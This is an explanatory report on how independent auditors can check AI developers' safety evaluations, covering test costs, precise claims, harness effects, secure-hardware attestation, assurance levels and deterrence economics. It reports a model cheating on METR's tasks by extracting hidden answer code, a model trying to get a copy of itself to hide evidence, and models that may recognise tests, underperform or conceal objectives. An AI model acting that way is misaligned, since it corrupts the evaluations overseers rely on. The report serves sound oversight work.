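# Designing third-party verification of AI safety evaluations when full verification is costly

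## What a third-party check of a safety evaluation involves

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work, in order to judge risk. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish some of the results. They might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or to answer laboratory questions relevant to making a biological weapon. Almost nobody who relies on the results can repeat the tests. In third-party verification, an independent organisation checks what the company reported, and a regulator, board, insurer or customer then acts on the checked result. Repeating every test in full would take more money, time and access than outsiders usually get, so someone has to decide which results to check, how thoroughly to check them, and what happens to a company whose report is wrong.

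These decisions became pressing in the autumn of 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun work there with access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, including METR. The terms remain unsettled. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI gave much the same answer to critics who found the access it offered too narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

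### One evaluation from test items to release

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's limited release on 26 June 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives enough detail to follow the work from start to finish.

An evaluation begins with test items. One of SecureBio's sets, World-Class Bio, consists of open-ended questions about niche biology that only a handful of specialists know. In another, the model must design genetic sequences that get past the screening software of commercial DNA suppliers. SecureBio chose these tests itself. When an AI company chooses the tests for its own model, an outsider must either inspect the items or trust that they are relevant to the danger and that nobody trained the model on the answers.

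The next step is to run the evaluation, and the score can depend on which version of the model is tested and how it is set up. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous queries and supplied a variant without the trained habit of refusing. SecureBio ran the model both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model carry out tasks. SecureBio presents its main results for a checkpoint that, according to a footnote, "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". It had to rely on OpenAI's word that customers later got the same model.

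Scoring looks more mechanical. SecureBio ran the model through World-Class Bio at least ten times and reported an accuracy of 68%, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship. An outsider reading a company's own figure would want to know how many attempts it was based on, whether it was the average or the best result, and who graded the open answers. Readers of the final report also have to consider what the company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Fuller disclosure would leave readers with less to take on trust, though a company can describe its method completely and still report a wrong number.

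The last step is the decision to release the model, which was up to OpenAI. After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. That result came too late to inform the limited release, but it could inform any wider one.

### Who wants what, and who knows what

The developer, the company that built the model and wants it approved for release or use, knows by far the most, including how it trained the model, which tests it tried and dropped, and what its staff worry about. It has reason to find flaws early, because a public disaster would hurt it more, but Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. A careful developer also has a selfish reason to want outside checks, since without them a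 careless rival can make the same safety claims for less money.

The auditor is the independent third party that checks the developer's claims. It knows how tests go wrong and may know how rival models behaved, but it sees only what the developer shows it. Auditors want to be right, and they want developers to give them access again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

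The decision-maker is whoever acts on the checked claim, and is usually the party that knows least. It can make two mistakes, approving a dangerous model or holding back a safe one. As of late 2026, developers mostly make their own release decisions, so the decision-maker is often an executive or a board in the same company, who shares at least some of the wish to launch. In the economic models, by contrast, the decision-maker is a separate party with its own interests.

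### Checking a result, running a new test, judging a company

The narrowest kind of audit checks a result that the developer has already reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this confirmation. An assessor can rerun the test with the same prompts and scoring, or review the method and reasoning without running anything. Assessors seldom repeat a whole suite of tests. They more often pick results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold, such as a score just below the level the company defines as dangerous. Even an honest rerun will not exactly match the reported result, because these models give different answers to the same prompt.

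An auditor can instead run a new evaluation with its own tests, as SecureBio did, and may find a danger that the developer never looked for. But different tests can legitimately give different results, so a bad result does not by itself show that the developer's report was false. Repeating the developer's test can confirm the reported score, but it doesn't show whether the test measured the relevant danger. The score could be exactly right even if the questions measured general microbiology and had little to do with making a weapon.

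Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and judge the whole company: its computing hardware, its protection against theft, its internal use of models, and how it makes safety decisions. They argue that a model can do harm without reaching a customer, so tests of single models leave much of the risk unexamined. They add that costs rise with the level of assurance an audit is meant to give.

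Most of the economic theory fits the narrow job best, because it needs a specific claim about a result that someone can find true or false, such as "this model scores below 20% on this test, run in this way". An auditor could investigate a claim like "our safety culture is strong" in many ways, but would have no clear point at which to call the developer's report false.

### What verification costs

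Computing costs depend heavily on the kind of test. Question-and-answer tests are fairly cheap. Tests of agents, in which a model works through a task over many steps with software tools, cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), or a little under $2 a run. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 for 3,069 runs, or about $41 each. It is not a safety test, and the two figures do not show a trend because the tasks differ, but they suggest what current models cost on hard problems. About 52% of the *AutoformBench* money went on tasks that at most one of the nine models solved, and tests for dangerous capabilities also have to use tasks at the edge of a model's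 ability.

Evaluating one system once can still be inexpensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. Repetition multiplies the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight repeats of the $40,000 exercise would cost about $320,000. The same survey finds that researchers can shrink question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of 3.5 at most. An auditor can save even less, because auditors usually need to know whether a score is below a threshold, not just which model ranked first.

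Saving on computing can also bias the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) an agent could use on each hacking task. It then estimated how long a task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours at 50 million. An underfunded check of a dangerous capability therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is.

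For a developer that spends $50 million or more on training a model, these sums are small. For a university group they can be prohibitive. Where the developer pays for the computing, expert time is probably scarcer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, and they had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. For a longer engagement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits a team of six to OpenAI for four months. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

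Delay mainly hurts the developer, which cannot sell a model while it waits and may lose the chance to launch before a rival. This is presumably why outsiders get so little time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days for testing Astra, a later OpenAI model, cut back its plans, and then received four. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists other cases, including two weeks for METR on one OpenAI model and less than a week for two groups on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor could start earlier, on an unfinished checkpoint, but would then know less about the released model.

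A third-party check can also expose secrets belonging to the developer or the auditor. A developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces; anyone who copies them has the model. Even METR, with the deepest access that Anthropic gives, does not see the model's architecture or customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The auditor has to protect its test items, because a developer that knew them could train its model for the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks private, withholds the solutions to others, and gives developers only summary scores. It also redacts hazardous findings, such as the details of how a model got past DNA screening, because they would teach readers the method. This secrecy makes the auditor's work harder for anyone else to check.

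### The design problem

Economists have long studied a similar problem in tax collection. A taxpayer knows what she earned and the tax office does not. Economists call information that only one party has private information. The office announces in advance what taxpayers must declare, what share of returns it will audit, and how much it will fine those it catches misreporting. A set of rules like this, which turns reports and checks into decisions, payments and penalties, is called a mechanism.

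Suppose the taxpayer owes $1,000 on income that only she knows about, and the office audits one return in ten at random. If she hides the income, she pays nothing nine times out of ten. For cheating to be no better than honesty on average, the tenth case must cost her at least $10,000, tax included. At that level the mechanism is incentive compatible, which means that no party gains by reporting falsely. (The sum assumes that she cares only about her average payment and that an audit never misses hidden income.)

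Suppose each audit costs the office $500 in staff time. If the threat of an audit works, everybody reports honestly and the audits find nothing. In any given year the office would then save money by quietly skipping them, but taxpayers who guess that it will do so will start hiding income again. The scheme therefore needs commitment, the ability to carry out announced checks and penalties even when they are no longer worthwhile.

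The developer is in a position like a taxpayer's, and the design problem is to get honest reports and good decisions with the least verification. If full verification, the most thorough check available, costs *c*, and the auditor carries it out with probability *p(r)* after the developer reports *r*, the expected cost is *c* times the average of *p(r)*. Setting *p(r)* to 1 for every report means paying the full cost each time, while setting it to 0 costs nothing but leaves everyone relying on the developer's word. The designer wants the smallest probabilities at which the developer gains nothing by misreporting and the decision-maker seldom errs. These probabilities can differ between reports. An auditor has more reason to check a report of very low danger, just as a tax office has more reason to check a return that declares very little income. The probabilities can also depend on a cheap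 test, which is an inexpensive, error-prone evaluation available beforehand, or on a challenge, in which the developer formally disputes an adverse result and so triggers the full check.

The simplest models of verification assume that a full check reveals the truth at a known cost. A tax inspector with the bank records comes fairly close to meeting that assumption, but an AI auditor may not, however much time and access it gets. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to generalize results beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that AI models notice when they are being tested and behave differently. If even a full check misses some false claims, keeping a developer honest takes more frequent checks or a heavier penalty than the tax calculation would suggest.

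## Stating the claim and choosing how deeply to check it

An auditor can't check the statement "the model is below the danger threshold". The developer might have tested an early version, cut each attempt short, or reported its most flattering run, and the statement would read the same. To turn it into a claim, the developer has to settle those choices in writing, preferably before it sees any results. A checkable version might look like this (the numbers are invented):

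> The model whose weights have fingerprint F completes fewer than 20% of the 200 tasks in set T when it runs in software package S with the tools listed there and with refusals and filters switched off. Each task gets ten attempts of up to 50 million tokens, and the score is the average over all attempts. An attempt that exploits a fault in the test environment counts as a success. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 20%. The claim lapses after six months, or as soon as the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

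The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from the file of weights, and changing a single weight produces a different string. The software package, called the scaffolding or harness, is the program around the model that presents the task, carries out the model's commands and manages its memory. The rule on attempts matters because a model that solves a task on one attempt in ten, for an average of 10%, will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Someone who wants to misuse a model can usually try again, so the average may be the wrong figure to compare with a danger threshold.

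Even honest reruns vary, so the claim also needs to specify how far a rerun's result can differ and still count as agreement. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. A new system prompt, a looser filter or an extra tool can change the risk while the weights stay the same, so a fingerprint of the weights alone can't show whether a finding still holds.

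### When the scoring rule or the harness decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

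METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data for several informative long tasks. If OpenAI had claimed a time horizon below 24 hours, the point estimate under METR's standard rule would have supported the claim, and the estimates under the other two rules would have contradicted it.

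METR had its rule in place beforehand and still considers none of these figures robust. Fixing the rule makes a claim checkable, but an attempt that ends in cheating is still weak evidence of whether the model could have done the work honestly. For a claim about danger, it seems safer to count cheating as success, or to close the loophole and run the task again. METR did conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

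The choice of harness can have just as large an effect. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that test how well a model works out unfamiliar rules, is not a safety test, but it offers an unusually clean comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These two scores used different settings for reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks. With effort at the maximum in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and the higher score cost about $17,000 to obtain, compared with about $26,000 for the lower one.

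OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI did those runs itself and benefits from a higher score, though ARC Prize's own figures for Astra support its finding. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it compares different companies' models on equal terms, while OpenAI argues that evaluators should use settings that match real use.

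For a claim about danger, OpenAI's argument is the better guide, because a person who wants to misuse a model will pick whatever setup works best. But a developer that wants a high score on a puzzle benchmark has the opposite incentive on a test of hacking ability. It could truthfully report the score from the weaker harness and appear well below a threshold that the model exceeds in the company's own products. Readers are unlikely to notice. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press, including TNW itself, widely made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

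### Reading the records and the argument

Once the claim is precise, the auditor can decide how much effort to spend checking it. The easiest check is to read what the developer already has: transcripts of the runs, prompts, scoring code, and the written argument that leads from the scores to a conclusion about safety. Reading these can reveal arithmetic errors, wrong grading, a best score reported as an average, and cheating that isn't visible in the final score. It won't reveal transcripts that the developer invented or runs that it left out, and it gives no independent evidence about which model produced the transcripts.

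*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates how much reviewers can achieve by reading alone. It examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind aimed to show that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that, to do severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these.

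Six reviewers, with backgrounds in system safety, machine learning and AI governance, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it, to avoid groupthink. They then checked the logic step by step, made their own list of ways the model could do harm, looked for counterexamples, and wrote three opposing arguments, all without running tests on the model.

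Many of the gaps the reviewers found were failures to specify the claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case did not make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant a small research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, although DeepMind was presumably working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.

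The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both incidents resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls, without any concealment. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion bar. These were accidents, and a deliberate saboteur might face closer scrutiny, but they suggest that one bad change can be enough to cause severe harm.

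Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model was not highly stealthy on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would not be highly stealthy in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed, a problem that needs separate treatment.

This is a lot to learn from about four person-months of work, but the result has two caveats. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a release decision or meant it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard. They also praised the case as unusually explicit, and a vaguer document would have given them less to criticise. They suggest that, with closer contact, they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing definitions before doing most of the work. It seems sensible for auditors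 generally to return a poorly specified claim to the developer before anyone spends money on testing it.

### Rerunning the test on a known model

The next step up is to rerun a sample of the developer's test. The auditor needs the test items, the harness, the scoring code and access to the same version of the model. A rerun can expose a misreported score, or a result that appears only under conditions the developer didn't mention, but it can miss problems in the part of the test that the auditor didn't sample. Rerunning the whole test removes the sampling problem, but an auditor who sends prompts to the developer's server still can't see which model answers them.

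Secure hardware can remove most of that doubt. A secure enclave is a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company operating the machine cannot read it. When the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of each layer of software it loads and signs the list with a key derived from a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer and the auditor can each compare this signed list, called an attestation, with the fingerprints of software they have inspected before sending in the model and the test.

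*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for running safety tests in an enclave. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test items and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint. SecureBio had no such check and relied on OpenAI's word that the checkpoint it tested was the launch candidate.

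The prototype was expensive because its enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run AI models. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. Most of the difference came from doing without a GPU; the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. GPUs with their own secure mode lose much less performance. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that throughput (the amount of text processed per second) fell by 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for one model and 27–30% longer for another. On NVIDIA's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that throughput fell by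 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low figure. Even the highest of these overheads is small compared with that of running a test ten times.

The harder problems are organisational. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an H100 enclave with prompts that no model had seen. Staff of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers, which kept the test hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The team describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs.

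The pilot also fell short of its own design. AVERI accepted that Google's software contained proprietary parts that no outsider could inspect, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip maker and the cloud operator do not collude. Google was both the cloud operator and the model's owner, so AVERI still had to place considerable trust in the company being tested. The pilot's model fitted on one GPU, but the largest models would need secure clusters of many GPUs.

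Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment to its model, which hides the weights but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The developer then proves mathematically that this model produced a given output, without revealing anything else about the model. These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time of 388 seconds for an existing system, zkLLM, to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a somewhat larger model. An agent test can use millions of tokens per task, so full proofs are not yet feasible for such tests.

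Some substitutes for a full proof take less work. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to an entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network for the checker to verify. This presumably gives weaker assurance than a proof of the whole computation. Karvonen and colleagues use no proof. Models choose each token partly at random, so the developer and the checker agree on a random seed in advance. The checker then feeds a sample of the outputs through its own trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one its copy would have picked. Over 98% match when the developer has run the stated model. If the developer has used a heavily compressed version, 300 tokens are enough to detect it almost every time. This method adds no work for the developer, but the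 checker needs a copy of the model. For a proprietary model, someone would have to hold that copy in an enclave or under strict controls.

None of these methods can show that the test was a good one, because an attestation only confirms which model got what score on which test. If OpenAI had run Astra in the Standard harness inside an enclave, the signed record would have correctly certified a score of 62.7%. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certified model can score over 99% on the audited items and under 30% on new items of the same kind. Auditors therefore need fresh items that are independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the developer should commit to the model before the auditor chooses the items.

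### Looking for what the developer missed

To find out whether the model can do more than the developer's score suggests, the auditor has to try to elicit the capability independently, using its own tasks, better tools, larger budgets and, where the stakes justify it, fine-tuning (training the model further, for instance on worked examples of the task). This requires a version of the model without refusals, and either the weights or a service that lets the auditor train the model without seeing them. Independent elicitation can show that a developer reported its test result accurately but was wrong about what the model can do. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% without any training, so a developer's first setup can evidently be far from the best one.

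One successful elicitation attempt refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but a failed attempt shows only that this auditor could not get the model to do it in the time available. Elicitation also provides no evidence about a model that the developer never handed over.

To verify a claim about a company, the auditor has to examine the organisation through staff interviews, records of release decisions, incident reports, and accounts of how the company used its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues list several ways in which a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. The auditor may have seen the best-behaved model of many. The tested configuration may have changed since. Safe parts may combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when an agent program splits them into small steps.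 The company may also protect its model weights poorly even if its public service is well guarded, so a thief could get the model without the safeguards.

An organisational audit can expose a skipped test, a release rule that managers ignored, or a riskier model in internal use, but it may miss careful concealment. It does not replace the cheaper checks, because good procedures do not guarantee that a particular score is right.

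### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, the auditor accepts much of what the company says, while at the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it. The group made the cost estimates itself and describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Main checks | What it can still miss |
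|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Reading documents; the auditor's own tests | Capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Training and test logs, computing records, decision records, staff interviews | Rerunning a sample of internal tests; deeper elicitation; confirming that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
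| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, physical sites, several independent audit teams | Hardware attestation; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification system | New evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

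In January 2026 the group considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. It proposed AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier system, meaning any system no more than a year behind the best, and wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. It thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

These levels grade confidence in a whole company, so they don't correspond exactly to the depth of checking that a single claim needs. An AAL-1 audit can include new tests by the auditor without rerunning the test whose result the developer published. Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, which makes sense if the aim is to account for all of a company's computing. Attesting a single test run takes far fewer resources, as the overheads on current GPUs suggest, and there seems to be no good reason not to do so in an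 AAL-2 audit for the claims that matter most. A decision-maker should ask which check the auditor applied to which claim, as well as which level the audit reached.

### Claims that behavioural tests cannot settle

Most of these checks rely on behaviour, meaning what the model does when given a task. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural evidence cannot support some claims that laws and standards now depend on, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

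A little probability shows how strong this argument is. Bayes' rule says that a clean test multiplies the odds that a model has a hidden objective by the ratio

P(clean test | hidden objective) / P(clean test | no hidden objective).

Suppose that a model without a hidden objective always passes, and that a model with one fails one test in ten. Each clean test then multiplies the odds that a model has a hidden objective by 0.9, and twenty independent clean tests multiply them by 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12. If a model with a hidden objective never fails, even a thousand clean tests leave the odds unchanged. The tests are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise similar ones. So the disagreement is largely about how well current models can conceal their objectives, which the tests themselves can't settle.

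The best reply is that a decision-maker may not need to know about hidden objectives yet. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its objectives matter less, and capability is easier to test. METR took this view of GPT-5.6 Sol and focused on capabilities, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for models at the time. DeepMind's safety case relied on inability for much the same reason. Seth and Sankarapu partly agree. They accept behavioural tests for narrow limits on capability but object to using them for broad ones, such as a general assurance that a model could not cause a catastrophe.

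METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, which suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It also said that outsiders cannot rule this out with ordinary tests before release. The reply therefore holds only while models remain too weak to do catastrophic harm, and METR expects objectives to matter more as capabilities improve.

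Seth and Sankarapu also want auditors to look inside the model, for example with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers had the model's weights and labelled examples, however, and a probe trained on known kinds of deception may well miss an unfamiliar kind. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not mature enough to fill the gap alone. They based their assessment of what auditors can see on the voluntary arrangements of 2024 and 2025, so the embedded evaluations that began in October 2026 may have narrowed the gap somewhat.

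Until such methods improve, the auditor can at least limit the claim to what the evidence supports. One such claim is "This version showed no sign of a hidden objective in these 500 test scenarios, or under this probe, whose error rates on known cases are as follows." An auditor could find that claim false. None of these checks could establish the broader and more comforting claim that the model has no hidden objectives.

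## Setting the rate, sample size and penalty for random checks

The economic theory of how often to check a claim dates to 1979, when Robert Townsend introduced costly state verification. In the textbook version, a borrower invests a lender's money, and only the borrower sees how much the project earns. The lender can check the borrower's report of those earnings, but pays a fixed cost each time. The check never errs, both sides know the odds of each outcome, and the lender can commit in advance to a rule for when to check. If the lender must either always or never check a given report, the best contract is ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed repayment, and the lender checks whenever the borrower claims to be unable to pay, and at no other time.

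As with the tax audits, a large enough fine keeps the borrower honest even if the lender checks only some of the time. Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) worked out the best rules for random checks. In Border and Sobel's model, the auditor checks people more often the less wealth they report. In both papers, anyone the auditor checks and finds honest gets some money back. Everyone pays more at the start, as with a deposit, and liars who are caught don't get it back.

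### The deterrence condition

Suppose a model has failed its safety test, and the developer would gain *G* by reporting a pass. An auditor checks the report with probability *p*, and a check detects the falsehood with probability *d*. Detection cancels the gain and adds a penalty *L*. The false report is then worth, on average,

(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdL*.

An honest report brings no extra gain, so honesty pays when this sum is zero or less, which means

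*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *L*)).

If a false report brings a gain of $50 million and a check detects 80% of false reports, the auditor has to check about 96% of reports when the penalty is $15 million, but only 12.5% when it is $450 million. The table gives the required rate for the same gain and other values of *L* and *d*.

| Penalty | Check detects 50% of false reports | Detects 80% | Detects 95% |
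|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | No rate is enough | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| $50 million | 100% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
| $150 million | 50% | 31.3% | 26.3% |
| $450 million | 20% | 12.5% | 10.5% |

Random checking saves a lot of money only when the penalty is large. If a check costs $1 million and developers file 20 reports a year, checking every report costs $20 million a year. With the $450 million penalty, random checking lowers that to an average of $2.5 million, but with the $15 million penalty it saves less than $1 million.

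A cap on penalties does more damage than these savings suggest, because when *d* is 0.8, no checking rate deters a lie worth more than four times the penalty. With a $15 million cap, even checking every report would not deter a lie worth more than $60 million, and an early launch of a leading model could well be worth more than that. The auditor could then only try to catch a larger share of false reports. To deter a lie worth $200 million, it would have to check every report and catch 93% of the false ones. However, *L* can include penalties other than fines, such as a lost contract, a slower review of the next model, or damage to the company's reputation, and some of these may harm the company more than any fine the law allows.

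Checks also need to come before the release if the penalty is smaller than the gain from lying. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) points out that a planner who audits before handing over a resource can withhold it from a liar, whereas a planner who audits afterwards can impose only a limited punishment. In the deterrence condition, a developer that keeps the gain loses only *L* when caught, so the required rate becomes *G*/(*dL*). For the $450 million penalty, the rate rises only from 12.5% to about 14%. The $15 million penalty no longer deters lying at any rate, because the developer comes out $35 million ahead even if the auditor always catches it.

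The condition also ignores the cost of preparing the report. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) includes this cost in a model of one AI agent reporting to another. Honest testing usually costs more than inventing a number, which adds to the temptation to lie. (The paper's printed inequality reverses the two costs, as its own payoff formulas show.) The effect is small at these stakes. If honest tests cost $2 million and invented results cost nothing, the required rate at the $450 million penalty rises from 12.5% to 13%.

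All of this assumes that the developer cares only about its average profit, knows the checking rate, and believes that the penalty will follow. The last assumption is probably the weakest.

### Sampling records within one evaluation

The value of *d* depends partly on how much of an evaluation the auditor looks at. Suppose that a developer has altered a share *a* of its test records and that the auditor recognises an altered record on sight. A random sample of *n* records misses all of the altered ones with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. To find at least one with 95% probability, the auditor needs

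*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *a*).

That comes to 149 records if the developer altered 2% of them, and 29 if it altered 10%. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about three divided by *a*. The total number of records has little effect on *n* when the total is large. In a set of 2,000, the auditor still needs to check about 143 to catch a 2% alteration. In a set of 200, where 2% means four records, 105 are enough.

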